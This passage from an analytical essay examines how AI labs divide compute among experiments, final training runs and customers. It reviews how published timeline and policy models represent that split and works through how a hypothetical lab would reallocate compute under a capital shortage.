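Researchers at a lab also often have to work without the quick, reliable score that the tasks gave the models after each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the difference was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

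An AI system doing research can save the most compute on experiments whose results it can predict, because the lab need not run them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. A simple guess is that the score will not change, and the best models' error was about halfway between the error of that guess and the lowest error that chance variation allows. But none of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component missing from the published literature. So AI systems might already replace some of a lab's routine tuning, which would let the lab cut those experiments first, but there is little evidence that they can replace the exploratory work that leads to new methods.

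### Labs behind the frontier

Labs that follow others can avoid some experiments by copying what works. They can read published research, hire people from the leading labs, or train on a stronger model's answers. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with much less training compute.

Denain and Wu suggest that such labs would spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, fits this prediction. Z.ai does not, since its share is close to OpenAI's. The comparison covers only three companies and has wide margins of error, so the pattern could easily be chance.

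Copying also has limits. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guesses that training on a stronger model's answers could save a lab several-fold in compute, but doubts that it could make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A follower must also work out how a method works and then spend perhaps three months on a new run, while the leaders keep advancing. MiniMax and Z.ai still spent most of their research compute on work other than final runs. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, plays down the importance of budget size. According to Jiemian, he told investors that success depends on how fast a company's models improve, which he attributed to "R&D efficiency".

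A leading lab that ran short of money could keep its final training runs, drop many of its riskier experiments and rely on other labs' discoveries. This would be less drastic than giving up large models altogether, as Inflection and 01.AI did. But the lab would then have to compete with cheap and free models whose developers had learned from the same leaders, and it would probably have to charge less. It would also depend on at least one other lab continuing to pay for experiments, and if capital became scarce for all the leading labs at once, there would be fewer discoveries to copy.

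## How timeline models represent the split

A timeline model is a quantitative model that forecasts when AI systems will reach stated capabilities. Its builders usually estimate research compute by multiplying a lab's total compute by an assumed share. The assumption behind that share is called the model's allocation rule. Published rules mostly ignore whether the lab can pay for its chips, so they help little in predicting the effects of tighter capital.

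### Fixed and scheduled shares

Romeo Dean's April 2025 compute forecast for AI 2027 includes a schedule of how the leading lab would divide its compute. He expected the lab's average fleet to grow from 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 15 million in the last quarter of 2027. The table shows part of the schedule.

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
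| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| AI systems doing research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean expected AI systems to take over much of the research work during 2027. Experiments would then become the bottleneck, so he raised their share steeply. He held the share for AI researchers at 6 per cent because additional ones would have lacked compute for experiments. He lowered the customers' share because he expected the lab to delay releasing its best models, which would be more valuable inside the company. Even so, the lab would use about 24 times as much compute for customers in late 2027 as in 2024.

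Dean called this part of his work "a best guess not an informed forecast". The uses that count as research compute add up to 65 per cent in 2024 and 70 per cent in 2026, fairly close to the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Dean's split of research compute fits the evidence less well. He gave training runs ten times as much compute as experiments in 2024, almost the reverse of what Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI that year. Definitions may explain some of the gap, since Dean's training runs could include models the lab never released. But he described only about 100,000 H100 chips pre-training a model for four months and the same number doing reinforcement learning for two and a half. Together, those runs would use about 22 per cent of what a fleet of 250,000 chips could do in a year, well short of the 40 per cent he gave to training runs.

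Dean forecast revenue separately from the compute split, using OpenAI's past growth and a projection by the forecasting company FutureSearch. A revenue shortfall would therefore leave his compute shares unchanged, even if the lab could no longer afford them. His figures imply that each H100-equivalent serving customers earns about $40,000 in 2026 and about $78,000 in 2027. He expected customers to pay for AI agents that work like remote employees, so the increase is possible. If revenue per chip stayed at $40,000, the lab would earn about $72 billion in 2027 instead of $140 billion, and Dean expected it to spend $100 billion on compute. The lab would need outside money to cover the difference, or it would have to give customers a far larger share of its compute than his schedule allows.

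Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used Dean's work to forecast how many models would exceed the compute thresholds in European and American rules. They assumed that AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They allocated 40 per cent of that compute to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to customers, experiments and other uses. Their median forecast was that 165 models would exceed 10^25 operations of training compute by the end of 2028.

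In a forecast like this, the share of compute that goes to training matters much less than growth. Cutting that share from 40 to 30 per cent removes a quarter of the training compute, which the forecast growth restores in under three months. Kumar and Manning let the growth rate vary at random around its median but kept the shares on their schedule. Their growth estimate also relied on a fixed split, because they inferred the growth of all AI compute partly from past growth in training compute. OpenAI's research share fell by at least ten percentage points in one year, so that inference could be fairly inaccurate.

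### Shares that ramp up, and shares that a planner chooses

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which he built at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a ramp. The fraction of compute that goes to training the largest model rises slowly at first, then faster once AI is useful enough to attract much more investment, and stops at a ceiling. A simple rule of this kind is

share = the smaller of (ceiling) and (starting share × (1 + g)^years)

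where *g* is the yearly growth of the share and jumps when AI passes a chosen level of capability.

A ramp reasonably describes a period when investors keep putting in more money. It works badly when they stop, because existing AI systems don't become less capable. The trigger therefore stays on, and the training share keeps rising towards its ceiling even though the lab is struggling to pay its bills.

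Whitfill and Wu treated a lab's compute for training, for experiments and for running models as separate choices, but their estimate of how labs trade experiments against staff took the rest of the split as given. To study whether AI could rapidly improve itself, they then supposed that an AI system could replace a human researcher, which gives

research labour = human staff + A × (compute for running models) ÷ c

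Here *A* is the quality of the lab's algorithms and *c* is the compute that one AI researcher needs. As written, the equation gives all the compute for running models to AI researchers and none to customers. Whitfill and Wu noted that adjusting *c* can fix this. If only a tenth of that compute went to research, *c* would be ten times as large and the lab would have a tenth as many AI researchers. The model still doesn't determine that fraction, which a lab short of money would have to decide.

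Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might change the whole economy, replaces the fixed share with an optimised one. Each year, an imaginary planner decides how much of the economy's output goes to consumption, to investment in chips and data centres, and to research into hardware and software. The planner aims to maximise the total value of present and future consumption, with later consumption counting for less.

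Epoch AI's model divides compute between training and inference. More compute for training and inference lets AI do a larger fraction of human tasks, and supplies more "digital workers" for the tasks it can already do. At the best split, one more unit of compute adds the same amount to the value of consumption whether it goes to training or inference. Automation raises output, which pays for more compute, in what Epoch AI calls an automation feedback loop.

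The planner in *GATE* can draw on the output of the whole economy, while a lab has only its revenue and whatever investors will add. The planner also counts every benefit of a discovery, including benefits to rivals and to customers who would have paid more than the price. These differences matter when money is tight. Epoch AI left out market structure to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. *GATE* treats software research as a separate investment, so it has no obvious way to represent a lab that must choose between an experiment and a final training run on the same chips.

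*GATE* has two optional settings that can partly reproduce the effects of a capital shortage by reducing total investment. One makes the planner undervalue research, as companies do when others share the benefits. The other makes investors uncertain about how much compute automation will need. Neither setting represents how pressure to repay lenders can make a dollar of revenue worth more today than next year.

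### A minimum share for customers

The shares in these models are forecasts. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, proposes that the American government set some of these shares by law to slow the development of the most capable AI systems. Its main compute proposal would require a lab to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making models more capable, including training, experiments and internal use.

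The customer minimum is there partly for financial reasons, since it takes compute away from research while letting the lab keep earning revenue. A minimum of 100 per cent would amount to a pause in AI development.

Serving and research are also hard to keep apart. A lab could pay an outside company to produce synthetic data on the lab's own models, count that company as a customer, and buy the data back for training. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on customers' data. Outside auditors would check how the chips were used.

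A rule like this might help a lab that needed cash, but perhaps not much. At most about a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, paying and free. If the lab doubled the compute it sold, it would probably have to cut prices. Revenue would rise by 41 per cent if the price elasticity were 2, but by only about 6.5 per cent if it were 1.1, which is close to the short-run estimates.

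The AI Futures Project tested its proposal with its current timeline model, the AI Futures Model. It applied the minimums from the point where AI fully automates software engineering, and it assumed that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. The modellers therefore set the research share by hand, as a constant. They found that a constant cut gains most of its extra time while capabilities are still fairly low. They would have preferred to gain most of it at later stages, which they think are more dangerous.

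### Gan's model of three competing uses

Gan built a model in November 2026 around the AI Futures Project's example. A lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, and at full speed the shares are 50, 5 and 45 per cent. The pace of progress is

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^½

*F* is the capability of the lab's best model, *x* is the share of compute in capability research, and *K* is the lab's total compute. The factor φ(F) measures how productive research is with a model of that capability, and rises tenfold over the modeled period. The exponent of one half expresses the square-root rule.

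Because compute keeps doubling every six months in this model, the effect of any cut shrinks over time. A lab that halves its research share starts at 71 per cent of the full-speed pace, but it reaches each later level of capability after a full-speed lab would, when it has more chips. By the end it passes each level at about 90 per cent of the full-speed pace. This may be one reason the AI Futures Project found that a constant cut causes most of its delay early. A lab whose compute had stopped growing because it could not raise money would stay at 71 per cent.

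Gan uses the model to ask who should give up compute if a regulator wants more safety research. The regulator wants to lower the chance that people lose control of AI without reducing customers' service by more than a set amount. If the extra compute comes from customers, they get less service during the period of rapid progress, but new capabilities arrive on time. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their compute but get better models later. They also wait longer for the lab to finish that research and turn its chips over to them.

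The answer depends on how many of those chips customers could use. In Gan's baseline, customers should pay if they could use more than 63.5 per cent of the fleet once the research is finished. Below that, delay costs them less, and taking compute from research becomes the cheaper way to reduce the risk. The example has two extremes:

| Extra safety compute comes from | Customers can use 95% of the fleet afterwards | Customers can use 45% of the fleet afterwards |
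|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

The numbers show how much risk the regulator removes for each unit of service that customers lose, so higher is better.

Under Gan's baseline limit on lost services, a lab could raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 per cent by diverting compute from customers. That would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent, or to 51 per cent if the lab did most of the safety work early. The starting figure of 75 per cent is a judgment from the AI Futures Project's example, so the sizes of these reductions are illustrative.

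Several assumptions can reverse the answer and favour taking compute from research. If capability research takes more than 64 per cent of compute, cutting its share by one percentage point causes little delay, so the compute should come from research regardless of how many chips customers could use. The same is true if research speed responds only weakly to compute, with an exponent below 0.31. Taking compute from research also looks better if customers lose a lot from each unit they give up.

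Gan applies the first of these to Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 per cent of the company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. Excluding free users lowers that minimum to 66 per cent. Anthropic has estimated, from one week's records, that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety. Subtracting safety research leaves about 62 per cent, just under the threshold. Gan acknowledges that the true research share could be below the threshold, and these figures are too close to it to settle the question.

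The model's main limitation for studying a capital shortage is that it leaves out money. Customers receive services of a certain value but pay nothing for them, and the lab earns no revenue and has no aims. Total compute grows even if the lab sells almost nothing. Gan says a model of how a rule changes the amount of compute would need to include investment, construction times and customer revenue. The current model also groups final runs and experiments as capability research.

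### One shortage under four rules

The square-root rule is still useful for comparing allocation rules, because it converts a compute split into a rate of progress. The following numbers are for a hypothetical lab.

A lab has 100 units of compute and uses 55 for research and 45 for customers. Each unit costs $100 million a year, and the lab has no other costs. Each unit serving customers earns $140 million a year. The lab earns $6.3 billion a year, pays $10 billion and relies on investors for the remaining $3.7 billion. Then money becomes tight, and the lab gives up 30 units, which its contracts allow.

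| Rule | Research | Customers | Pace of research | Revenue | Needed from investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 55 | 45 | 100% | $6.3 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Keep the shares constant | 38.5 | 31.5 | 84% | $4.4 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Protect customers | 25 | 45 | 67% | $6.3 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Protect research | 55 | 15 | 100% | $2.1 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Apply a cash premium of 1 | 26.6 | 43.4 | 69% | $6.1 billion | $0.9 billion |

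The last row uses the formula from the customers-first model. It assumes that 55 to 45 was the best split before the shortage. A premium of 1 then doubles the weight on customers from 45 to 90, so research gets 55 ÷ (55 + 90), or 38 per cent, of the 70 units.

The same loss of chips leaves research at 67 to 100 per cent of its old pace, depending on how the lab divides the remaining compute. A forecaster who kept the shares constant would predict 84 per cent, while a lab that valued cash highly would manage 69 per cent. The 69 per cent figure is close to the result of protecting customers only because of the numbers used here. With a smaller premium on cash, it would move towards the constant-share figure.

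The gap between the rules also depends on the exponent, which Gan assumes rather than estimates. With an exponent of 0.3, protecting customers leaves the pace at 79 per cent instead of 67. With an exponent of 1, where half the compute means half the progress, the pace falls to 45 per cent.

These figures compare the lab with its own past. Forecasters usually expect the fleet to grow, so they would compare the actual fleet with the planned one. If this lab had planned to double its fleet and keep the same split, it would have had 110 units for research. The 38.5 units left under a constant share would then give 59 per cent of the planned pace.

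Of the options in the table, protecting research gives the best pace but leaves the lab in the worst financial position. The lab spends $3 billion less on compute but loses $4.2 billion in revenue, because each unit of compute it took from customers was earning more than it cost. It now needs $4.9 billion from investors, up from $3.7 billion before the shortage. If investors were unwilling to provide the smaller amount, they are unlikely to provide the larger one, and the lab would have to give up more chips or move some back to serving customers, perhaps within months.

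With only 15 units left for customers, the lab could recover some of the lost revenue by raising prices. If the price elasticity of demand were 1.1, revenue would fall only to $5.7 billion and the lab would need $1.3 billion from investors. At an elasticity of 2, which is more plausible for a lab with close rivals, it would need $3.4 billion, hardly less than at the start.

### What a better representation needs

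A model that could handle a capital shortage would track at least three uses of compute: customers, final training runs and experiments. Whitfill and Wu's method shows why the last two should be separate. They divide a lab's compute for experiments by its compute for training to measure how many experiments it can run at close to the size of its best models.

Suppose the 55 research units in the illustration are split into 5.5 for final runs and 49.5 for experiments, a ratio of 9 units of experiments to each unit of final runs. These are roughly OpenAI's proportions in 2024. If research falls to 25 units and the lab cuts both uses in proportion, the ratio stays at 9, so the lab can run as many of these experiments as before, but on smaller models. If it protects its final runs, only 19.5 units remain for experiments and the ratio falls to about 3.5. The square-root rule gives 67 per cent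 of the original pace in both cases, although the lab would be doing different research.

The model would also need a financing constraint. In its simplest form, the lab can keep its chips only if

cost of the fleet ≤ revenue from customers + new money from investors

In the illustration, 70 units of compute cost $7 billion, and each unit used for customers earns $0.14 billion. The minimum number of units the lab must allocate to customers is the cost that investors don't cover divided by $0.14 billion.

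| New money | Least for customers | Most for research | Fastest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.7 billion | 23.6 | 46.4 | 92% |
| $2.1 billion | 35 | 35 | 80% |
| $1.4 billion | 40 | 30 | 74% |
| None | 50 | 20 | 60% |

Without new money, the lab would have to sell more compute than it did before the shortage, or shrink again.

Labs also promise capacity to large customers, so the model should include a minimum service level. If this lab had committed 30 units, research could have at most 40, and the pace could not exceed 85 per cent however much investors put in. The commitment would make a difference only if investors put in more than $2.8 billion, because with less than that the lab would already have to give customers more than 30 units to earn the revenue it needs.

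Nobody outside the lab knows how it would choose within those limits, so a forecaster would do better to run the model with several allocation rules than to pick one. Limited financing rules out some of them. If investors offered $1.4 billion, the lab could afford neither to protect research nor to keep each use's share of compute constant. Research would then get between 25 and 30 units if customers wanted no more compute than they had before, and the pace would be between 67 and 74 per cent.

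A forecast that runs for several years would also have to make revenue depend on research. If the lab's models fell behind and each unit serving customers earned $112 million, a fifth less than before, the lab would need 50 units serving customers to cover the same bill with the same $1.4 billion. A lab that kept 30 units for research in the first year would have 20 in the second.
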